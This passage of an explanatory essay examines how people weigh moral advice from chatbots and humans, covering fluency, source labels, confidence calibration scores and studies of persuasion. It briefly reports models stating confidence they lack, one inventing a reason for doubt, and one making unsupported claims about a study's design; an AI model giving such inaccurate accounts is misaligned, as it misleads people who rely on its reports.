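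More than forty years later, in the lecture *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) described much of his own work as showing that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn those who fail to save a distant child at a similar cost. Singer acknowledges that people must still choose which belief to give up. A philosopher can be very good at finding such conflicts without having a reliable way to resolve them.

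Sarah McGrath's work raises a further doubt. According to Richter's *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), she argues that when someone disagrees with you on a moral question and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are, you should accept that the mistake may be yours. Ethicists disagree with one another about cases, principles and whole theories. Schuster and Kilov, citing McGrath, compare them with dermatologists. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it, but no such test exists for a dispute between two ethicists. Another ethicist might have given some of Appiah's readers the opposite advice, and the rating studies would then have compared the AI's advice with that instead.

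Other philosophers think this goes too far. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges the conclusion that people can't regard their own moral judgement as more credible than the judgement of people who disagree with them. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, agrees that philosophers are not moral experts but rejects the argument from disagreement. Richter adds that many objections to moral expertise assume an expert must know the single true answer to each question, which its defenders don't have to claim. Disagreement among ethicists is a good reason not to treat any one ethicist's answers as the correct ones, but it doesn't show that their advice is no better than average.

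The most direct evidence comes from *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). The experiment tested whether the order and wording of moral problems affected the judgements of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, you can stop the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it.

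Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case like the hiker. People gave the two acts the same rating 24% of the time when the diversion came first, but 45% when the hiker did. The researchers found no evidence that philosophers were less affected than everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings in one order and 56% in the other, though this comparison included only 99 of them.

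Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people, and you can either save 200 for certain or take a 1-in-4 chance of saving all 800. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options described the same outcomes as deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%. Asking people to reflect and making them wait before answering didn't reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems.

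The psychologist David Mandel replies that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the change of mind reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same pattern should then have appeared when people saw a second case with the opposite wording, but people's choices moved closer to an even split. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

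These results count against the idea that ethicists have especially trustworthy first reactions to hard cases. They count less against an ethicist who writes a column, who has longer to think and has to give reasons. Ethicists could also be swayed by wording as much as other people and still be wrong less often overall. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier studies in which philosophers did better on problems designed to trigger a wrong first answer, and philosophy graduate students were better than several comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Comparing a piece of advice with an ethicist's is probably a better test of its reasons than of its verdict.

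This makes comparisons with Appiah hard to interpret. If he notices things in a dilemma that most readers miss, readers who prefer GPT-4's answer may still be missing them. If he doesn't, a win over him means little more than a win over any thoughtful person who writes well. Still, people can often recognise a good reason that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Someone who never considered that your uncle might have turned down another laptop because of your promise will probably see at once why it matters. But one of the answers has to mention it, and the reader's preference doesn't show whether they chose an answer for that reason.

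## Setting aside style and the name of the source

Readers can like a piece of advice because it reads easily or because they trust whoever they think wrote it, regardless of what it recommends. They can also dislike good advice because they think it came from a machine. You can remove the name of the source and much of the style before you compare two pieces of advice, and research on both gives some idea of how much this matters.

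### Easy text and clever authors

People seem to treat how easily they can process a statement, its fluency, as a sign that it is true. Schwarz (2018) explains in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that they do this even when the cause of that ease is unrelated to whether the statement is true.

The colour of the letters can affect whether people judge a statement true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

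The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much judgements typically vary. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about half a standard deviation across 70 studies.

The colour effect may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online experiments based on a later version of the study, in which an easy statement sometimes follows several hard ones. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading, but people were no more likely to believe those statements. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought. Similarly, the finding that trivia seem truer when worded concretely rather than abstractly shrank to almost nothing when other researchers repeated the study.

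Fluency may also affect what readers think of an author. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate programmes in English. In one version he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and in another he replaced every third such word. Stanford undergraduates each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered excerpts −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

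Students rated the author of a sociology dissertation 4.80 out of 7 for intelligence when its long words were replaced with shorter ones, and 4.26 when they were not. Yet in a separate poll of 110 Stanford students, 86% said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

Oppenheimer's evidence is weaker than it first appears. In four of his five experiments, the published statistics imply that chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly 5% to 10% of the time. All four differences were in the same direction, which gives the finding some support, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

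For the remaining experiment, Oppenheimer waited until his department's printer was low on toner and then printed copies of an essay. Students who read a faint, streaky copy rated the author more intelligent than those who read a clean one, by 5.0 to 4.0. Oppenheimer thinks the students could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

Only 27 students took part, so this result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that people who mentally deduct points from AI advice for polish could easily deduct too many. If you rewrite the text, you don't have to guess how much to deduct.

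### When ease is a fair clue

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' theorem to argue that the ease of processing a statement can be evidence that it is true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so if people encounter true statements more often than false ones, true statements will tend to feel easier.

Suppose that 60% of true statements feel easy to read, but only 30% of false ones do. The likelihood ratio is 2, so ease of reading raises a 50% chance that a statement is true to 67%. Now suppose that a language model writes so smoothly that 95% of its true claims and 95% of its false ones feel easy to read. The ratio is then 1, so ease of reading is no evidence that a claim is true. Most of the model's claims may still be true, but that would be an equally good reason to believe the few that feel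 awkward.

Reber and Unkelbach's condition probably holds better for familiar ideas than for smooth sentences. "Keeping your word builds trust" is easy to accept partly because you have heard it all your life, and people presumably say it because it is usually true. But familiarity with a moral claim mainly shows what the people around you believe. In Schuster and Kilov's imaginary society that glorifies youth, the mistaken view about old people would be the familiar one.

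People may be able to learn to respond differently to writing that is easy to read. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people treat fluency, the ease of processing a statement, as a sign of truth because experience has taught them that the two go together, so different experience could reverse the effect. Someone who kept finding mistakes in a chatbot's smooth answers about train times might learn to distrust its smoothness, because they can check the times at the station. People seldom get such clear feedback on moral advice, so they have little chance to learn how far its smoothness misleads them.

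### Whether style explains the AI's lead

AI text is often polished but not simple, as in GPT-4's phrase about "personal autonomy" in the robbery example. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared models' arguments with people's, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary, yet they were about as persuasive as the people's.

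The long words may not count against the models as much as Oppenheimer's results suggest. He studied needless long words, which an algorithm had sometimes put where they didn't quite fit. A model's long words usually fit, and clear organisation may make up for them.

Warren, Nichols and colleagues argued in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (November 2025) that stylistic language explains the high ratings GPT-4 received in the study by Aharoni and colleagues. Liew, Tan and colleagues summarise this idea in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) as the claim that specialised language and sophisticated wording predispose readers to see the AI as morally superior. Aharoni and Nahmias published a reply in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*.

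The explanation is plausible, especially for pairs such as the robbery, where GPT-4 and the student reached the same verdict. But wording is hard to separate from reasons. "Autonomy" is an impressive word, but it also names something that the robber violated and the student didn't mention. When GPT-4's answers differ from the students' in both style and reasons, we can't tell which difference made readers prefer them. A direct test would be to rewrite the students' answers in GPT-4's style, and GPT-4's in the students', without changing the reasons.

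Garcia, Qian and Palminteri came closer to such a test in *A moral Turing test*. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two early models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and collected a yes-or-no judgement with a short justification for each. Some scenarios were non-moral, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar, or personal ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

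Another 230 people, mostly in Britain, then read about 45 answers each. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its judgement and its justification.

Participants agreed more with the human answers on non-moral questions. On personal dilemmas they agreed more with the AI's answers, although the difference was significant only for the newer model, text-davinci-003. That preference may have little to do with style. The researchers averaged agreement with the judgement and with the justification into one score, and in personal dilemmas text-davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person for several less often than the human writers did. Participants often rejected such sacrifices too, so they may have preferred its judgements.

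The researchers also had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite the older model's answers in one or two short, simple sentences with occasional spelling mistakes. Readers of the rewritten answers showed no significant preference for either source in personal dilemmas. The older model's lead hadn't been significant before the rewriting either, so this result doesn't show that removing the style removed the preference.

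The paper is inconsistent about surface features. According to its abstract, length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced both people's guesses about the source and their agreement. In the detailed results, which are more reliable because they include the actual tests, these features influenced the guesses, but only first-person wording influenced agreement, and only in the rewritten set. Words linked to the moral content did predict agreement. People disagreed more with justifications that used "lives" or "save" and agreed more with those that used "murder".

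Style may therefore do more to make an author seem clever than to make readers accept a verdict. That would fit Oppenheimer's experiments and Aharoni and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4's widest lead was in perceived intelligence. But Garcia and colleagues used brief justifications by old models, and style could have more effect in a current chatbot's long reply.

### Warmth and apparent competence

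Tone can also affect how readers see an adviser. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, communication researcher Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University distinguishes giving a correct answer from appearing to reason, care and communicate appropriately. A sentence such as "I can see how torn you are about this" makes a chatbot appear to care, whatever it recommends.

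Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, who read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagined asking a chatbot for advice. Those who found chatbots more likeable and more intelligent tended to see them as more morally capable, but not as more autonomous or intentional. People can apparently credit a chatbot with moral ability without thinking it has a will of its own.

This is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because the researchers didn't vary the tone and nobody received any advice. A person who generally likes chatbots might give them high marks on every question. An experiment would need to present good advice in warm and cold versions, with the same recommendation and reasons in each, and then do the same with bad advice. If warmth raised the ratings of both equally, readers couldn't use it to judge which advice was better.

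### What readers do with the source

A famous name can influence readers more than simple writing does. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, 39 students read one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The simpler translation raised the rating by about 0.8 points, and telling students that the author was Descartes raised it by about 1.7. The name is a good reason to think that the author was intelligent, but it doesn't show that the paragraph is right.

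The source of a statement can also keep other cues from affecting whether people believe it. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw statements attributed to an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Some statements came with a picture that gave no evidence for them but presumably made them easier to process. The source affected how true participants thought the statements were, but the pictures made no difference.

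Readers tend to judge moral advice less favorably when they think it came from an AI. They chose the AI's answer slightly more often when Meincke and colleagues hid the source labels. Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. This held for non-moral questions and for both kinds of dilemma when the researchers combined the results for the two models.

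The pattern in Garcia and colleagues' data may not be due to prejudice. They didn't tell participants who had written each answer, so people who disliked an answer might have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues' result is better evidence of prejudice because they chose which readers saw the labels.

Removing the label doesn't fully hide the source. In Garcia and colleagues' study, participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the set with the older model and 71% in the set with the newer one. Longer answers, a lack of typos and little use of "I" made them suspect an AI. So did the word "appropriate", because the models often repeated the wording of the question. For example, when the question was about leaving a man who needed help by the roadside to protect your car's leather upholstery, text-davinci-003's answer began with the statement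 that this was "not appropriate".

The shortened, misspelled versions were harder to identify, but readers still did slightly better than chance. Style and source are therefore partly the same problem, since a reader who recognises a chatbot's style can be both impressed by it and prejudiced against it. There is no reason to expect these two errors to be the same size, so they may not cancel out.

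### Comparing the bare advice

You can reduce both errors by removing the style and the names, then comparing what remains. You need at least two pieces of advice, such as a chatbot's and a friend's, or two answers that recommend different things.

1. Ask someone else to remove the names and toss a coin to decide which advice comes first.
2. Have them reduce each text to its recommendation, its reasons and the facts behind them, in plain language.
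3. Have them make the two versions about the same length without adding or dropping any reasons.
4. Decide which version you prefer and write down why before you find out who wrote it.

If nobody can help, you can rewrite the advice yourself and reread it the next day. You will probably remember which is which, but you can still ask whether each reason would seem as good if the other adviser had given it.

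A second chatbot can also do the rewriting. Garcia and colleagues' instructions, without the spelling mistakes, are a reasonable model: keep the meaning and ideas, use simple language, and cut the text to a sentence or two. You then have to check that the chatbot hasn't improved the advice by filling gaps, as a model did with the Reddit comments in Kumar and colleagues' study.

Take GPT-4o's passage in favour of selling your laptop to the stranger, and your friend's message, "u told him 200 so its 200". In their original forms, the passage looks thoughtful and the message looks careless. Reduced to about the same length, they might read:

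- Sell to the stranger. You'd get $100 more, nobody saw the offer coming, and your uncle will probably understand.
- Sell to your uncle. You told him he could have it for $200, so that is the price.

It is now easier to see that GPT-4o's advice leaves out the promise. The passage also called the stranger's offer a fair market opportunity, which just means that somebody has offered more. Calling it fair made the sale sound fair to everyone without giving a reason. The new equipment and the course are also gone, because they are only ways to spend the $100. If you needed the course to keep your job, that would be a separate reason and should stay.

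Your choice now depends on how much a promise to your uncle matters compared with $100, and on whether he would really understand. You could phone him to ask how he'd react. Neither adviser suggests this, and rewriting their advice won't reveal an option they both missed.

The same treatment can reveal that advisers who recommend the same thing disagree about why. GPT-4o's passage in favour of your uncle becomes "Sell to your uncle. Keeping your word makes people trust you, and his gratitude will please you more than $100." Your friend thinks you should keep the promise because you made it. GPT-4o's reasons are mostly about what you would gain. They would be much weaker if your uncle had forgotten the deal and nobody else knew about it, but your friend's reason would not.

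Readers can mistake length for thoroughness, but an answer may also be long because it contains five good reasons. Cutting it to one reason to match the length of a text message changes the advice being compared. It is better to give each reason roughly the same number of words and accept that one version will be longer.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this procedure leads people to better moral decisions. The best argument for it is that it removes things that can change a reader's preference without changing the advice. It also has drawbacks, which are more serious for some questions than for others.

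Removing style from advice can change its meaning. Oppenheimer points out that a long word is sometimes the most precise one. Suppose you have to decide about a risky operation for a parent who can no longer choose, and an adviser tells you to decide as your parent would have. A plain version that tells you to do what is best for your parent changes the instruction, because your parent might have refused an operation that the doctors considered best. The plain version also needs to keep words such as "probably" and "unless", because they limit the adviser's claim.

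Knowing who gave the advice can also help you judge it. A hospital ethicist, for example, may have seen many families face the same operation, and that experience is worth considering. Once you have compared the texts on their own, you can consider the source as separate evidence.

Tact and clarity are also part of good advice. If the advice is to phone your uncle, it matters how you raise the subject, because he might hear a question about the other offer as a demand for another $100. A summary that says only "phone your uncle" omits any kind wording the adviser suggested, so it helps to reread the original texts after you have chosen between the summaries. You might decide that your friend gave the better reason for keeping the promise and still use the chatbot's wording to turn the stranger down.

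## Reading confidence and checking calibration

The plain versions of the advice about your laptop still contain words like "will" and "probably". These words may change how much you trust an adviser, but they are useful only if the adviser is right more often when it sounds more certain.

### Why confidence persuades people

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisers who each estimated the chance that certain stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both got the same number of the 24 stocks right, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

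The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the experiment that asked about accuracy, they thought this adviser had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right.

Trusting the more confident adviser often makes sense. If one passer-by tells you the station is definitely on the left and another thinks it might be on the right, you would probably go left. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that people's confidence often rises with their accuracy, although the link can be weak. In the stock experiments there was no link, because the researchers had made both advisers equally accurate.

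### When a mistake breaks the spell

People stop trusting confidence when they catch a confident adviser in a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this in two experiments about witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes the designs in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007).

In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness got a detail wrong, claiming that a campus thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was.

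The first experiment had about 12 students per version, so its result needed repeating. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the uncertain one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a person's calibration. People seem to have to learn to use that evidence. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged 5 and 6 did not.

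You can use AI advice in the same way, as long as you check some of its claims yourself. If a chatbot confidently tells you that your laptop came out in 2021, and you find 2019 on the label underneath, you have some reason to doubt its confident claims about your uncle too.

Sah and colleagues studied what happens when checking takes effort. Their participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The fictional advisers were either confident (95% sure on average) or unconfident (30%). In the part of the study that varied accuracy, each adviser was either always right or always wrong.

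In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated a confident adviser slightly higher than a less confident one if both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5), but lower if both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. Some got it free, some got none, and others could give up a lottery ticket to get it. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

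Participants who got no feedback moved, on average, 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. They couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. When feedback cost a ticket, the figures were 77% and 54%. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, versus 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence swayed only the people who never bought feedback, although they may have differed from the buyers in other ways.

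Readers of moral advice usually don't find out whether the verdict was right, and checking the facts takes some effort. If they behave like these students, they will check least when the advice sounds most confident, which is when a mistake would mislead them most.

### Putting a number on calibration

Suppose you collect 100 claims that a chatbot stated with 90% confidence and find that 72 of them are right. The chatbot is overconfident by 18 percentage points. When an adviser uses several levels of confidence, researchers work out the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more claims. They call this average the expected calibration error.

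Another common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Each of the 72 right claims adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 28 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 23.4, so the average score is 0.234. Lower scores are better. If the chatbot had given every claim a 72% chance, it would have scored 0.202. If it had always said 50%, it would have scored 0.25 whatever the outcomes. An adviser gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so it can't gain by exaggerating.

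If a chatbot is right about 72 of 100 claims and says it is 72% sure of each one, its confidence scores won't help you tell which 28 to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an adviser that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores.

A more useful chatbot might be 90% sure of 60 claims and get 54 of them right, and 45% sure of the other 40 and get 18 right. It also gets 72 right in total and is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.153, and you know which claims to check first. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a formula that separates the two qualities:

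Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is squared, discrimination measures how well the adviser's confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, and uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are right. With 72 right out of 100, uncertainty is 0.202. The first chatbot scores 0.032 − 0 + 0.202 = 0.234, and the last scores 0 − 0.049 + 0.202 = 0.153.

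Researchers also measure discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

### What readers pick up from an explanation

A model can contain useful information about its own reliability that readers never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. They didn't see the model's own probability.

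The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' normal explanations did worse, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, and overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the models' answers.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at spotting wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." That difference could be due to chance. A reader who feels surer after three paragraphs about a promise to an uncle may be making the same mistake, unless they contain reasons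 the reader can assess.

The researchers then selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as a low-probability answer that began with "I am not sure". Participants were noticeably better at judging these answers. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they recognised a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. People with a family dilemma are probably in a stronger position, since they often have some idea of the alternatives.

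### How well current models state their confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used old models, and few people can see a chatbot's internal probabilities. But you can ask a chatbot how sure it is, and several studies from 2026 have tested the answers.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on science, reading, logic and other questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models three times on each of 41 questions about invented financial documents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model choose open mathematics problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and then try to solve them.

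| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models on mixed questions (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 on financial documents, answers stated at 90% or more (Sánchez) | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same documents, answers stated at 90% or more (Sánchez) | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open mathematics problems (Khaitan and colleagues) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

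The near-perfect match between Fable 5's confidence and its accuracy comes from the easier version of the task, where the folder held only relevant documents. With irrelevant ones mixed in, its stated confidence was 93.5%, but it was right 88.9% of the time. Sánchez also found that the software marking the answers had rejected some correct ones, so the models may have been somewhat more accurate than these figures show.

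The mathematics result is the most extreme, but there the model was predicting whether it would solve a famously tricky kind of problem, not rating an answer it had already given. Its estimates were still informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70.

Models also differ a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than the random guesser, and one of Google's newer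 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worst at 0.367. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the average calibration error was 2.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A stated 90% from one of the better models is therefore informative, especially compared with a 60% from the same model. But it would be a mistake to take the number literally without knowing how that model does on that kind of question. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

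### Why a moral verdict has no score

Suppose a chatbot is 85% sure that you should sell the laptop to your uncle. To calculate a Brier score, you would need to enter 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike with a weather forecast, you can't learn which to enter from what happens later.

The 85% could mean either the chance that selling to your uncle is the right thing to do or the share of thoughtful people who would recommend it. These can differ, since you might expect only 60% of thoughtful people to agree with you and still be 95% sure that you are right.

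The studies above show that a single model's calibration changes with the subject and difficulty of the questions, so a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be on moral ones. Researchers could score moral questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether the robber in the alley did wrong, but those questions are easy, and a model's confidence on easy questions is a poor guide to its confidence on hard ones.

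### What you can check instead

You can still check the factual claims in the advice by asking the chatbot to list the facts its recommendation depends on, with a probability for each, and then looking up the ones you can. Prices for similar used laptops will show whether $300 is a normal offer, and you can call your uncle to ask whether he minds.

One dilemma rarely contains enough facts to measure calibration, but you can keep a tally over several. Suppose a chatbot gives 90% confidence for each of ten unrelated claims, and at least three turn out to be false. The chance of this is 7% if its claims at that level are right 90% of the time, and 56% if they are right 72% of the time. The result is eight times as likely in the second case, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence from only ten claims.

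A good result is less informative. While Sánchez was writing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. This is a single incident, but it shows why readers can't assume the rest is right just because the easily checked facts are. Checking those facts also can't show whether the model gives a promise the right weight.

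Another option is to ask the model how many people out of 100 would choose each course of action, and compare its prediction with a survey. Michael and colleagues did something similar with lifespans. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They scored the answers using US life tables, which show how ages at death are spread across the population. For the 1-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%.

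A model makes the equivalent moral mistake if it predicts that 95% of people would keep the promise when only 60% would. It has missed a real disagreement, so its confident verdict deserves less trust. The models that sounded sure about the kidney may have made a related mistake. The section on track records covers tests of models on dilemmas where people disagree.

An AI can predict what people think without giving good moral advice, because most people can be wrong, as in Schuster and Kilov's imaginary society. Most readers also have no survey about their own dilemma, so the check is more practical for researchers comparing models than for someone selling a laptop.

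The easiest check is to ask the same question in several new conversations and see whether the stated confidence stays about the same. If you get 90%, 55% and 80%, you can ignore all three. If the verdict itself changes, you have a bigger problem, which the section after next covers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models with several versions of each prompt and found that their confidence was fragile. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right about 16% of the time in one comparison, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points.

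Stable confidence can also be misplaced. In the easier version of Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers, but about 17% of them were marked wrong. The factual check is probably the most useful of these checks to a layperson, because it can also change what they decide to do.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

A single confidence figure may not show whether a chatbot doubts the facts or how much they matter. It might be certain that your promise to your uncle matters more than $100 if he is relying on it, but only 70% sure that he is. In that case, it makes sense to phone him. Or it might be certain that he is relying on the promise, but only 70% sure that this outweighs the money. A phone call won't settle that, so you will have to think about how much the promise matters.

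Both could come out as "I'm 70% sure you should sell to your uncle". A well-hedged answer would separate them, perhaps like this:

> I would sell it to your uncle for $200, unless he is happy to release you from the deal. I don't know whether he has turned down another laptop since you agreed. If he has, you have a stronger reason to keep your word. I also don't know whether you need the extra $100 for something urgent, such as rent. If you do, I would explain that to him before deciding. Even if he hasn't lost anything by waiting, I think the promise outweighs $100, but some reasonable people would give it less weight in a casual family deal. It would be wrong to tell him the laptop has broken.

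Each doubt about facts comes with something you could find out. The doubt about values is in a separate sentence, so you can see that more information won't remove it. The last sentence has no hedge because the lie would be unacceptable however those doubts were resolved.

GPT-4o's passage for the uncle did almost the reverse. It included an unhedged guess about his gratitude and didn't mention that people might disagree about the promise.

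### Hedging can be a style too

A chatbot can easily imitate both confidence and modesty, so neither tone is a good reason to trust its advice. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". If you ask a chatbot how confident it is, its answer is more generated text, which may or may not reflect its accuracy.

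Steyvers and colleagues made models sound unsure by telling them to, and participants' confidence in the answers fell. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but invented a reason for doubt, saying that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

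Thoughtful readers may be especially easy to impress with moderate confidence. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. If the people who rate a model's answers share this preference, training on their ratings will make the model hedge more, whether or not it becomes better calibrated.

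You can test a hedge by moving it to a different dilemma. "There are many valid perspectives, and only you can decide" would fit just as well in an answer about your parent's operation, so it contains no information about the laptop. "If he has turned down another laptop, you have a stronger reason to keep your word" wouldn't make sense there, and you can ask your uncle whether he has.

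## Examining the reasons given

A stated reason lets you judge advice for yourself. If your uncle has turned down another laptop because of your deal, for example, you can see why that matters without trusting whoever pointed it out. But several recent experiments suggest that people often follow moral advice about as much without reasons as with them.

### What makes moral advice persuasive

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments to find out whether people who follow AI moral advice are weighing its reasons or deferring to the AI. They used everyday dilemmas in which your own interest conflicts with someone else's. The researchers call advice egoistic if it favours you, like the passage for the stranger, and altruistic if it favours the other person, like the passage for your uncle.

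In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas with advice and answered on a scale from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one). GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to this gap. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

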